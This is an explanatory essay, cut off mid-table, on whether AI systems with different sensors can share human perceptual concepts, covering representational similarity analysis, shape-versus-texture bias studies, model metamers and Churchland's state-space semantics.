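# Machine representations and human perceptual concepts: do different sensors allow a match?

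## What would it mean for a machine's representation to match a human concept?

People acquire many of their concepts through the senses. A child learns what "red", "loud" and "cup" apply to by looking, listening and handling things. Artificial systems now use the same words, or sort things into the same categories, but their inputs are camera images, laser measurements, sound recordings or written text. Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists ask whether such a system's representations can match a person's concepts, and how anyone could tell. Their work combines an old dispute about whether thought depends on the senses with newer experiments that compare artificial neural networks with one another and with human brains and judgments.

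A person who has drunk from hundreds of cups sees one on a kitchen table and picks it up. A robot's laser scanner sweeps the same table with pulses of light and times the reflections to produce a cloud of points in space, which the robot's software labels "cup". A text-only model, a language model trained without images, sound or other sensor data, has no contact with the table. Its training text contained many sentences in which "cup" appeared near "tea", "handle" and "spill", and it computes a particular list of numbers when the word appears in its input. All three have some internal state associated with cups. Whether those states match depends on which of several relations "match" refers to.

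### Sensors, representations and concepts

A *sensor* turns events in the world into input for a system. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) lists the usual sensors in artificial agents as cameras, microphones, pressure-sensitive pads and accelerometers, which all produce digital signals. The eye similarly turns light into nerve impulses. A *modality* is a kind of input, such as images, sound, touch or text. Another survey, *Neural Brain* (2025), groups large AI models by modality. Some take in only text or only images, while multimodal models combine several kinds of input, most often vision and language, sometimes with video, audio or touch.

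Researchers disagree about whether text input counts as sensing. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, David Chalmers (2024) distinguishes three features of a sense as ordinarily understood: it supplies input from the outside world, involves a rich kind of experience, and involves analog or picture-like representation. Seeing a cup has all three, but any of them can be absent. Mental imagery needs no input, unconscious perception involves no experience, and a digital sensory system need not represent anything in analog form. A text-only model receives input, so one can argue that it has a sense of some kind. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues the opposite, because text arrives without gesture, emotional tone, continuity in time or a shared situation, and even models that accept images do not explore with a body. These objections concern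 how much information about the world reaches the model and by what route, but something can count as input however little it conveys and however indirectly it arrives. The route is still different, since the scanner receives light from the cup itself, while everything in the model's text about cups came through people who had seen some.

A *representation* is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses. The wet ring a cup leaves on a table carries information about the cup, but it is not a representation in this sense because the table does not use it. In a brain, the usual candidate is a pattern of activity across many neurons. In a neural network, it is a list of activation values, one for each unit in a layer. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how such lists arise in a language model. The model splits text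 into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a list of numbers, and estimates which token will come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Tokens that occur in similar contexts, such as "cup" and "mug", end up with similar numbers.

"Near" here means a short distance apart in an *activation space*, which has one dimension for each unit in a layer and one point for each possible state of the layer. In a layer of only two units, "cup" might sit at (0.9, 0.2), "mug" at (0.8, 0.3) and "ladder" at (0.1, 0.9). The straight-line distance is about 0.14 from "cup" to "mug" and about 1.06 from "cup" to "ladder". Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, but the calculation is the same. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) treats brain regions the same way, with neurons as the dimensions and activity patterns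 as the points.

A *perceptual concept* is one that people ordinarily acquire and apply through the senses, with red as the standard example. Chalmers notes wide agreement that sensory representation can be part of what makes up the concept red, and much less agreement that the same holds for the concept two. The concept cup is less clear-cut than red. The linguist William Labov asked people to name vessels of varying shape. His results, reproduced in the Université Sorbonne Nouvelle teaching handout *Sémantique distributionnelle*, show that the choice between "cup" and "bowl" depends on the vessel's relative width and its contents, with food shifting the choice to "bowl". Andersen's *Cups and glasses* (online 2008) started from the hypothesis that children first draw a sharp line based on one or two perceptual features, and learn only later that the line is vague. The human concept is therefore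 somewhat vague itself, and a machine that calls a wide, soup-filled cup a bowl may disagree with one person and agree with another.

The *content* of a representation is what it is about, and *grounding* is whatever connects the representation to that thing. This is referential grounding, one of five uses of the word that Coelho Mollo and Millière count. It ties a system's state for "cup" to actual cups. Sensorimotor grounding ties that state to the system's states for how cups look and feel, and relational grounding ties it to "mug", "drink" and other words. The other two uses concern conversation, where speakers make sure they mean the same thing, and databases, where a program looks up stored facts about cups. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that referential grounding is the fundamental one, because linking a word to an inner picture leaves open what connects the picture to the world.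 The argument seems sound, though philosophers disagree about what establishes that connection.

Sensors also determine which parts of the world a system can respond to. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1934) used the word *Umwelt* for the world as a creature's own senses and actions present it. His best-known example is the tick, which responds to butyric acid, a substance mammals give off, and ignores almost everything else around it. Uexküll asked which things register with the tick and expressly set aside how butyric acid smells to it. Yet he also held that every Umwelt belongs to a subject, and Feiten, in *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt*, stresses that these are therefore private worlds of experience, which science cannot enter. Uexküll is unlikely to have granted an Umwelt to a laser scanner, since he classed telescopes and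 microphones as perception tools, which a subject uses. Applied to machines, the word can safely mean only the part of the world to which the machine's sensors and outputs are tuned. For the scanner, that part includes the cup's shape and position but not its warmth or the smell of coffee.

### Four kinds of match

Suppose a warehouse holds cups and bowls, and every cup has a tag underneath. A machine with a tag reader can separate the cups from the bowls, producing the same two groups a person would. The machine and the person match in the sense that they *sort the same things together*. This kind of match is the easiest to test because it only requires comparing outputs.

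It guarantees very little else. A person finds a teacup more like a mug than like a measuring cup, and finds the widest cups close to bowls. In the tag-reading machine, the state for a teacup may be closest to the state for whichever vessel has the next serial number. The person and the machine therefore lack *the same pattern of similarities*, or a structural match, which holds when two systems place items near to and far from one another in the same way, whatever their internal parts. Their states are also not *about the same things*. If someone moves a tag from a cup to a bowl, the machine puts the bowl with the cups, which suggests that its states are about tags that happened to be on cups. A person looking at the cup also experiences something white and smooth, but nothing about a tag reader gives reason to think that it has any experience, let alone *the same experience*.

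Real systems show the same gap between sorting and structure. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) states that two systems can agree in their outputs while their representations differ, or the reverse. Kriegeskorte and Kievit report an example from the human brain. The neuroscientists Brouwer and Heeger scanned people who were looking at colours and examined V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and V4, a later one. Activity in either area was enough to tell which colour a person was viewing, but only in V4 did the distances between activity patterns follow the arrangement of colours in human perception.

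Structure matters because it affects how a system handles things it has not met before. Later stages of processing can easily group items that lie close together in a representation, which is why Kriegeskorte and Kievit call this geometry a basis for generalisation and abstraction. The tag reader cannot recognise a new cup that has no tag. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) gives the human example of an alchemist and a chemist, who both think about substances but represent them so differently that learning and generalisation suffer.

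Two representations can also present the same thing differently. In Uexküll's example, a cup grows larger in visual space as a person lifts it to the mouth, while its size in tactile space stays the same. Sight and touch represent the same cup, and the person usually does not notice the discrepancy. Conversely, a machine's states might agree with human words in most uses but still pick out something else. In a later blog post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that language models track features of the world that are useful for prediction or reward but do not match human concepts at all, even though people wrote the training text.

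Bertrand Russell gave a classic treatment of the difference between being about the same thing and having the same experience of it. In *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), he says that people are acquainted with whatever they are directly aware of, without inference, such as the particular brown of a table they are looking at. They know a thing by description when they know only that exactly one thing fits some phrase, as most people know Bismarck as "the first Chancellor of the German Empire". Bismarck's friends and later historians had different descriptions in mind but still made judgments about the same man. A text-only model resembles the historian more than the friend, but the comparison is limited because Russell held that every proposition a person can understand consists wholly of constituents the person is acquainted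 with, so description must rest on acquaintance somewhere. He also held that a person is acquainted only with a cup's colour, shape and hardness, and knows the physical cup itself by description. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description* adds that philosophers still dispute whether such privileged direct knowledge exists.

### Measuring a pattern of similarities

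Of the four kinds of match, the pattern of similarities is the easiest to quantify across very different systems. No one can say which unit in a network layer corresponds to which neuron in a brain area, and the two differ in how many they have. In *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed a measure of structural match, known as RSA, that doesn't require pairing units with neurons. It takes the distances between every pair of items in one system and correlates them with the distances between the same pairs in the other.

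RSA has three steps. First, the researcher presents the same set of items to both systems and records the activation pattern that each item produces. Next, for each system, the researcher calculates the distance between the patterns for every pair of items and enters the distances in a table called a representational dissimilarity matrix. The rows and columns list the same items, so the diagonal holds zeros and every other distance appears twice, which leaves *n*(*n* − 1)/2 separate values for *n* items. Finally, the researcher correlates one system's values with the other's. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of distances rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means that they have no linear relation, and −1 means that one rises exactly as the other falls. One of the matrices can come from behaviour, such as people's ratings of how alike the items are, so RSA can compare a machine with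 human judgment directly.

Three colours are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that three systems, A, B and C, yield these distances:

| Pair of colours | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| red and orange | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| red and blue | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| orange and blue | 3 | 7 | 9 |

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is calculated from how far each value lies from its own system's average. A's average is 2.67, so its deviations are −1.67, 1.33 and 0.33. B's average is 6, so its deviations are −4, 3 and 1. Multiplying each of A's deviations by the matching one of B's and adding the products gives 11. The square root of the sum of the squared deviations is 2.16 for A and 5.10 for B, and these multiply to about 11.02. Dividing 11 by 11.02 gives a correlation of about 0.999. C's average is also 6, but its deviations are 1, −4 and 3. Their products with A's deviations add up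 to −6, and dividing by the same 11.02 gives a correlation of about −0.54.

The numbers reflect how each system arranges the colours in the table. A and B put red close to orange and both of these far from blue, as people do. C puts red close to blue and orange far from both. But C still separates all three colours, so it could name them as reliably as A, and all three systems would score the same on a sorting test.

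The calculation doesn't depend on how many dimensions either system has or what they stand for. System A could have one unit, with activation 0 for red, 1 for orange and 4 for blue. System B could have three units and place red at (0, 0, 0), orange at (2/3, 4/3, 4/3) and blue at (3, 6, 6). In B, the straight-line distance is 2 from red to orange, 9 from red to blue and 7 from orange to blue. A's unit might respond to the wavelength of light, while none of B's units has a meaning an engineer could name. The second step of RSA keeps only the distances, so renumbering the units or rotating the whole space changes nothing. *NeuroLens* (2026) relies on this property to compare recordings of neural activity made on different days, when the recordings have no axes in common.

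Overall size doesn't affect the correlation either, so it doesn't matter that B's distances are roughly twice A's. The tutorial *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* likens this to comparing the street plans of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo, which could have the same layout even though one city is vastly larger. Many researchers go further and correlate only the rank order of the distances. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends this because there is seldom good reason to expect distances in a model and in a brain to rise in strict proportion. The rank correlation is 1 between A and B, and −0.5 between A and C.

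Three distances, however, are far too few to serve as evidence. They can be ranked in only six orders, so randomly shuffling B's colour labels would still give a ranking identical to A's one time in six. Shuffling is also the usual test. The researcher shuffles the item labels many times, recalculates the correlation each time, and counts how often it is at least as high as with the real labels. Nili and colleagues put the minimum for this test at seven items, since six can be arranged in only 720 ways, and their software calls for at least twenty, which would give 190 distances. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* used 24 objects, and so 276 distances, to compare two kinds of brain recording with the layers of an image-recognition network.

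*What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) applied the method across a wider gap, comparing a language model's representations of picture captions with people's brain responses to the pictures and their judgments of how similar the pictures were. It tested each correlation against 1,000 shuffles and estimated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation any model could be expected to reach given that people differ among themselves. A middling correlation is hard to interpret without this ceiling. For example, 0.4 is poor if one person's distances correlate with another's at 0.9, but about as good as possible if they correlate at only 0.4.

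RSA is one of many such measures. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, Alex Williams cites a review that counted well over thirty. Williams distinguishes measures that compare geometry, like RSA, from those that test how well activity in one system predicts activity in the other. A geometric score is the same in both directions, but prediction can succeed in only one, because a richer system may contain everything needed to reconstruct a simpler one, but not vice versa. Williams advises reporting several measures, which is reasonable because a high RSA score can also mislead, for instance when both systems respond to an incidental feature of the items, such as brightness.

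Two systems can also match in structure while representing different things. If system B represented three musical tones at distances 2, 9 and 7 instead of three colours, and we paired the tones with A's colours, the correlation would still be 0.999, although one system would deal with light and the other with sound. It is harder to judge what a structural match implies about experience. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* reports that, across the senses, stimuli that people experience as similar tend to evoke neighbouring neural states. This is good evidence that structure and experience are linked in humans, who can say what seems similar to them, but system B's distances would be the same whether or not it experienced anything.

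## How do sensors and architecture shape what a machine represents?

Whether two systems match in structure depends first on which differences in the world their sensors detect. Every sensor reduces its input to a limited set of measurements, and things that one sensor distinguishes can produce identical measurements in another. Architecture and training then determine which of the detected differences a system keeps, and how far apart it places the things that differ.

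### What a sensor discards

Suppose that light comes in only four wavelength bands, and write (4, 0, 2, 2) for a light with four units of energy in band 1, none in band 2 and two each in bands 3 and 4. Sensor A has two detectors. One adds up bands 1 and 2, and the other adds up bands 3 and 4. Sensor B also has two, but one measures band 1 alone and the other adds up bands 2, 3 and 4. Three lights, P, Q and R, give these readings:

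| Light | Energy in the four bands | Sensor A | Sensor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (4, 0, 2, 2) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| Q | (2, 2, 2, 2) | (4, 4) | (2, 6) |
| R | (4, 2, 2, 0) | (6, 2) | (4, 4) |

Sensor A cannot distinguish light P from light Q, and sensor B cannot distinguish P from a third light, R. Neither sensor is better, since each distinguishes a pair that the other cannot. If each sensor's two nonzero distances are equal, representational similarity analysis (RSA) gives a correlation of −0.5 between the sensors' distances for the three pairs. Two systems can therefore differ in which things they represent as similar before either has learned anything.

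A program that receives only A's readings gets (4, 4) for both P and Q, so it calculates the same result for both. Adding layers or training data doesn't change this. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) states the principle for networks that pass signals forward through a series of stages. If two inputs produce the same state at one stage, no later stage can recover the difference between them.

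That holds only for what can be recovered from the one signal. With a filter that blocks band 2, a second reading from A would be (4, 4) for P and (2, 4) for Q. Adding sensor B would also distinguish P from Q, though A and B together still give identical readings for (4, 0, 2, 2) and (4, 0, 3, 1). Prior knowledge can help too. If no lamp in the building emits anything in band 2, then a reading of (4, 4) cannot come from Q. This is an inference about the likely source, and it fails if someone brings in a lamp that emits in band 2.

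Current multimodal models combine sources in roughly this way. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested six models with an image and a verbal cue that disagreed slightly about the same quantity. All six gave the image more weight in the conditions where an ideal statistical observer would do so. But when five of them were retested without an instruction to combine the sources, they followed the ideal weights much less closely in some cases than in others, with slopes from 0.21 to 0.71.

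The human eye has the same limitation as sensors A and B, though it has three kinds of colour detector instead of two. Its cones respond mainly to long, medium or short wavelengths, so the brain receives only three responses to a patch of light, however complicated its spectrum. Lights with different spectra that produce the same three responses look identical, and vision scientists call them *metamers*. Screens depend on this when they mix red and green light to make yellow, since the mixture may contain little or no light from the yellow part of the spectrum. People can still tell nearly two million colours apart, according to an estimate cited in *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception* (Akbarinia, 2025).

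### What different sensors register

A camera's colour filters only approximate the human cones. It can separate two fabrics that match for a person, and confuse two that a person can separate, much as A and B do. Other sensors differ from the eye far more:

| Sensor | What it registers | What it misses or registers poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | Light in three colour bands at each pixel, added up over the exposure | Distance, warmth, fast changes during the exposure |
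| Event camera | The place and time of each change in brightness | A still scene in front of a still camera, and usually colour |
| Lidar (laser scanner) | Distance in each direction, from the travel time of laser light, and the strength of the reflection | Colour, clear glass, detail between the measured points |
| Radar | Distance, and speed towards or away from the sensor, from reflected radio waves | Colour, fine shape, materials that reflect radio waves weakly |
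| Thermal camera | Infrared radiation from surfaces, which mostly indicates their temperature | Visible colour, most print, anything behind window glass |

A life-size photograph of a cup can produce almost the same camera image as the cup itself. Lidar easily distinguishes the two because the photograph is flat. But lidar gives the same readings for a red cup and a green cup if they have the same shape and reflect the laser equally well. Dividing the scene into objects takes further processing with either sensor.

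Differences between sensors matter more for some concepts than for others. Shape affects the readings of a camera, a lidar and a pressure-sensitive pad, so all three could support some representation of roundness. A single-wavelength lidar doesn't capture the difference between red and green, so a system with no other input could at best guess colours from features that tend to accompany them, as it might guess that a fire engine is red.

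Most research on machine vision uses ordinary photographs, which already reflect human perception. Engineers gave cameras three colour channels because people have three kinds of cone cell. Photographers point the camera at things that interest them, usually hold it upright and often put the main object near the middle. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) note in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* that models mostly classify images by what is in the foreground, and call this bias benign because it agrees with human intuition. People also choose the category labels. When a network trained on such pictures resembles human vision, some of the resemblance may come from how people made the pictures.

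The features a network relies on depend a good deal on the kind of images it is trained on. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, trained one architecture on everyday photographs, medical images and overhead images of land, and then removed shape, texture or colour from the test images. The networks for photographs depended most on shape. Those for medical images relied more on colour, and those for overhead images depended on texture more than the other two groups did, which makes sense because a field or a residential area has no characteristic outline.

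### The same information in different codes

Sensors also determine the form in which information arrives. Two codes can preserve every distinction and still imply different similarities. Harnad, Hanson and Lubin showed this in *Categorical Perception and the Evolution of Supervised Learning in Neural Nets* (1991), using very small networks with eight input units. Their stimuli were eight "lines" of lengths 1 to 8. Line 4 was 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 in a place code and 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 in a thermometer code.

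Both codes identify each line perfectly, but in the place code any two lines differ in exactly two units, so the straight-line distance between them is always √2, or about 1.41. In the thermometer code, line 4 is at a distance of 1 from line 5 and 2 from line 8, which preserves the order of the lengths. The researchers also tried two variants of each code, making six codes in all. One variant let activity spill into neighbouring units, and the other suppressed the neighbours to sharpen the boundaries.

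For each code, they trained 50 networks to reproduce their input and measured the distances between lines in the hidden layer, which lies between input and output. They then used each network as the starting point for ten more, which also had to sort lines 1 to 4 into one category and lines 5 to 8 into another. After the first stage, all the lines were equally far apart in networks with the plain place code, while in those with a thermometer code, lines were further apart the more they differed in length. After the second stage, with all six codes, lines in the same category had moved closer together, lines in different categories had moved further apart, or both.

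People show a similar effect, which psychologists call *categorical perception*. Two yellows look more alike than a yellow and a green that differ by the same amount in wavelength. In the networks, learning to sort produced the effect regardless of which code was used.

The codes did affect how well the networks learned. The plain place code and the place code with suppressed neighbours produced the most networks that never learned the categories. Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1995), in *Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets*, repeated the experiment with twelve lines and three categories, and in one version trained the networks to sort only the lines at the ends of each category. A network with the spill-over thermometer code then sorted the lines in between correctly, but one with the plain place code did not. Networks this small are poor models of an eye or a camera, but they make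 it possible to separate the effects of the task and the code, which is hard in larger systems. The task set the category boundaries, and the code determined whether a network could sort lines it had not been trained on. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell later compared networks that received the same colours in different codes.

### Architecture and training goals

A network's architecture limits how it can combine its inputs. A convolutional network applies the same small filters, often only three pixels wide, at every position in an image. A unit in an early layer therefore responds to a small area, and a unit can combine information from most of the image only after several layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches. At each layer, it uses *attention* to update every patch's representation with a weighted mixture of the others, and it calculates the weights from the patches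 themselves. It can therefore combine information from opposite ends of an outline from the first layer.

The training goal determines which combinations are worth learning. A network trained to match human labels can discard anything that does not help distinguish the labels. Self-supervised training uses no labels. One common method trains the network to produce similar representations for two crops of the same picture and dissimilar ones for different pictures. A network trained to reproduce the whole image has to keep detail that a classifier could discard.

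Colour gives the clearest evidence that a network's training goal affects what it represents. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, De Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) took a convolutional network trained to name the objects in photographs and replaced its final layer, keeping the rest fixed. They trained the new layer to sort coloured words into a few narrow bands of hue, then tested it on every hue in between. If the network represented colour as a smooth continuum, the borders between its answers should have moved whenever the training bands moved. The borders mostly stayed in place, which suggested that the network represented about seven colour categories.

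Ten people did a comparable task, matching a coloured disc to one of seven others, and the borders between their colour categories largely agreed with the network's. In both, the categories were narrow between red and yellow and broadest in the green region. A control network with the same architecture was trained on the same photographs, but only to tell natural scenes from man-made ones. Its borders were much less like the human ones. The architecture and the colours in the photographs were therefore not enough to produce human-like categories, although the researchers found that the distribution of those colours might partly explain where the borders fell.

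Akbarinia extended the comparison to 24 networks that shared an architecture and a set of about four million training images, mostly of indoor scenes, but were each trained for a different task. The test used 209 colour samples that earlier studies had assigned to eight colour categories such as pink, brown and green. The best network agreed with people on 82% of the samples and the worst on 16%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Networks trained on object classification and other tasks concerned with meaning had the most human-like categories, followed by those trained on three-dimensional tasks, and then those trained on tasks such as finding edges in a flat image.

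Akbarinia also tried a much simpler method, assigning each sample to the typical colour with the nearest red, green and blue values. This agreed with people on 68% of samples, so some of the match comes from the camera's colour channels, which people designed around human eyes. But the networks trained on flat-image tasks received the same channels and agreed with people far less often, so training can also undo a human-like arrangement. The networks' graded responses agreed better than their final categories did, with an average correlation of 0.65 outside the flat-image group, so comparing only the categories exaggerates the differences between networks.

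### Shape and texture

For people, an object's shape is usually the best guide to what it is. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether this was also true of convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Networks and people assigned each image to one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, and ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, chose it 22.1% of the time. For three other networks, the figure was between 17.2% and 42.9%.

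Convolution alone did not explain the gap. When the researchers repainted the training photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category, the same architecture reached 81%. A network can classify many ordinary ImageNet pictures without using outlines. A modified ResNet-50 that could combine information only within patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the correct label among its first five guesses for 70% of them.

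The size of the original gap owed something to the design of the test. Burgert and colleagues point out that the borrowed texture covered the background as well as the object, which favoured texture in the networks, and that people answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which favoured shape. They replaced the conflict with removal. Twenty people and a range of networks classified photographs that had been cut into squares and shuffled, or smoothed to reduce texture. The table shows how much of their original accuracy they kept:

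| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 squares | Shuffled, 6 × 6 squares | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% |
| Vision transformer trained with captions (CLIP) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

The basic network's accuracy fell most when the fine shuffle broke up small parts, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. But the network still differed from people, since it also lost about a fifth of its accuracy when texture was removed and people lost almost none. The distinction between a small shape and a coarse texture is also partly a matter of definition. The table shows that better training removed much of the difference between the network and people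 without a change of architecture.

The original test's scoring also has problems. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a network which recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one which recognises 80% and 20%. Such low rates occur in practice. When convolutional networks could choose from all their labels, they named the shape in only 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. Kim and colleagues built a new test from separate, clearly recognisable shape and texture images. A standard ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 on the old test to an almost neutral 0.49 on the new one. Two families of large vision models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, preferred shape.

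Other recent studies report differing results, partly because they use different tests. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks still favoured texture on conflict images, and that language guidance during training shifted them towards shape. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), which used the images of Geirhos and colleagues, ordinary convolutional classifiers leaned towards texture, while models trained to generate images leaned towards shape. When Gavrikov and colleagues gave vision-language models the same images as multiple-choice questions, the models chose shape in about 53% to 74% of the cases where they chose either shape or texture. Rewording the question moved one model's score between 49% and 72%. A strong texture bias is thus common in older convolutional classifiers but is not a general property of machine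 vision.

A poorer sensor early in learning can also make a network's representations more human-like. Infants see blurred, low-contrast and weakly coloured images, whereas networks usually train on sharp photographs from the start. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) varied the training images to mimic the development of human sight from birth to age 25. On the conflict images, the shape score of a ResNet-50 rose from 0.34 to as much as 0.90. Most of the effect came from contrast. Networks trained with only the contrast changes reached 0.73, compared with 0.41 for blur alone. Presenting the stages in chronological order worked better than shuffling them. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) imposed similar limits on self-supervised networks that learned from videos, and these also became more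 robust to degraded images.

A high shape score is weaker evidence than it seems. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised an ordinary network's score about as much as training on repainted pictures did. Lu and colleagues tested networks on large shapes formed by the arrangement of objects in a scene. Their most shape-biased network recognised 36% of the shapes. A network trained on repainted pictures recognised only 14%, despite its high score on the conflict images. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, recognised 15%.

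### Differences that networks ignore

Tests of shape and texture examine cues that researchers chose in advance. Feather and colleagues used a method that doesn't require choosing a cue. They recorded the activations that a natural image produced at one stage of a network, then altered random noise step by step until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. The resulting image, called a *model metamer*, may look nothing like the original, although the network responds to both in nearly the same way from that stage on. Lights P and Q are also metamers, but the difference between them is lost in sensor A itself rather than in a network's learned processing.

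People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. If a network ignored only differences that people also ignore when they recognise objects, a metamer made from a picture of a dog should still look like a dog. Metamers from early stages generally remained recognisable, but those from the latest stages of ten visual networks often resembled noise, and people recognised them at close to chance level. Two networks trained to recognise spoken words gave the same result when listeners had to pick the word from 793 possibilities. Some of these networks were among the best predictors of activity in the brain's visual areas at the time, so predicting brain responses well did not ensure that a network ignored the same differences as people.

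Late-stage metamers of self-supervised networks were also mostly unrecognisable, so training on labels did not explain the failure. Nor did reliance on texture, since training on repainted pictures brought no improvement. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny alterations designed to mislead it, made the metamers clearly easier to recognise, but never as easy as natural images. People were better at recognising the metamers that other networks could also recognise. This suggests that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network, and that the task does not require ignoring it, since other networks learned the same task without doing so.

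The test measures only how people judge the network's metamers, so a network could pass it and still react to differences that people ignore. But it is stricter than checking whether people and the network give a photograph the same label, because it reveals when their agreement holds only for natural images.

### Sending vision to the auditory cortex

Another way to separate input from architecture is to give a region of an animal's cortex input from a different sense. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the surgery, which Douglas Frost developed in hamsters and Mriganka Sur in ferrets. In newborn animals, the surgeon damages a region of the midbrain that normally receives fibres from the eye, and cuts the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus. Fibres from the eye then grow into the auditory thalamus, which relays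 visual signals to the auditory cortex.

Trained ferrets with this wiring could still tell lights from sounds after researchers destroyed the usual visual relay, but they could no longer respond to the lights as visual when the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) accept that the rewired region drove the behaviour, but caution that detecting a light is a simple task, which the auditory cortex might manage by applying its usual processing to a new signal. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* reports that some neurons in this region respond to visual stimuli even in ordinary ferrets.

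Recordings from individual cells give stronger evidence that the input changed the cortex itself. In 2000, Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Sur reported that cells in the rewired auditory cortex responded selectively to lines at particular angles, about as sharply as cells in normal visual cortex. They also found that cells with similar preferences were grouped together, but the groups formed a less orderly map than in visual cortex. Long-range connections within the rewired region were patchier and more regular than in normal auditory cortex, but less so than in visual cortex.

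## Can minds with different sensors share the same structure of concepts?

The rewired ferrets suggest that input can shape how a system organises itself, but two systems might receive different signals and still arrange their concepts in the same way. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could establish that two systems do this, and about whether such systems would have the same concepts. Much of the dispute began with the work of the philosopher Paul Churchland, who uses neural networks as his model of the mind.

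### Concepts as positions

Churchland's *state-space semantics* identifies a concept with a position or small region in an activation space. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, distinguishes an early version from a later one. In the early version, each axis of the space stands for a property. In one of Churchland's diagrams, the three axes stand for three ranges of wavelength, and each colour is a point whose coordinates give the strength of each range.

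In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) discuss another of Churchland's examples, a space in which each point represents a face. The diagram has three axes, though Churchland thought a realistic space would need at least twenty. Faces that look alike lie close together, but only if the axes are suitable. If one axis gave the person's weight instead of the width of their nose, distances would no longer predict which faces look alike.

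Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore had first attacked the view in their book *Holism* (1992). Their objection runs as follows:

1. Two people's concepts are similar, on Churchland's view, if they occupy similar positions in the same space.
2. Comparing the positions therefore requires knowing that both people have the same space.
3. Two spaces are the same only if they have the same dimensions. Since positions are supposed to give meanings, the dimensions must themselves mean the same.
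4. Deciding whether a dimension in one mind means the same as a dimension in another requires an account of sameness of meaning.
5. Sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain, so the explanation is circular.

Someone could escape the circle by allowing only sensory properties, such as hue or loudness, as dimensions, and saying that people share these because they have the same senses. Fodor and Lepore suspected Churchland of tacitly assuming this, and considered it a deeply implausible form of empiricism. Restricting dimensions in this way would also rule out shared concepts between systems with different sensors. A space built from a laser scanner's readings would have no dimension in common with one built from hue, saturation and lightness.

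Churchland replied in 1998 with the later version of his view, in which the axes no longer matter. Townsend explains that a concept's content now depends on where its point lies relative to the other points. Averaging a network's activation patterns for all the examples of a category it has learned gives a typical point, or prototype. The distances between prototypes reflect how similarly the network represents the categories. These distances can match even when two networks have different numbers of units and their units respond to different things, so two very different networks could have the same arrangement of prototypes.

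### Four "species" of colour network

Churchland's main evidence came from Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, used essentially the method that Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed ten years later as representational similarity analysis (RSA). They trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. An instrument had measured the light from each sample at wavelengths between 400 and 700 nanometres. Laakso and Cottrell presented the samples in four codes, which they compared to the senses of four different species:

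| Code | Input units | What the network receives for one sample |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 | Light intensity at 12 wavelengths, each as a number from 0 to 1 |
| Binary | 96 | The same 12 intensities as eight-digit binary numbers |
| Gaussian | 60 | The same 12 intensities, each as a bump of activity across five units |
| Sequential | 3 | The three digits of the sample's place in the list, from 001 to 627 |

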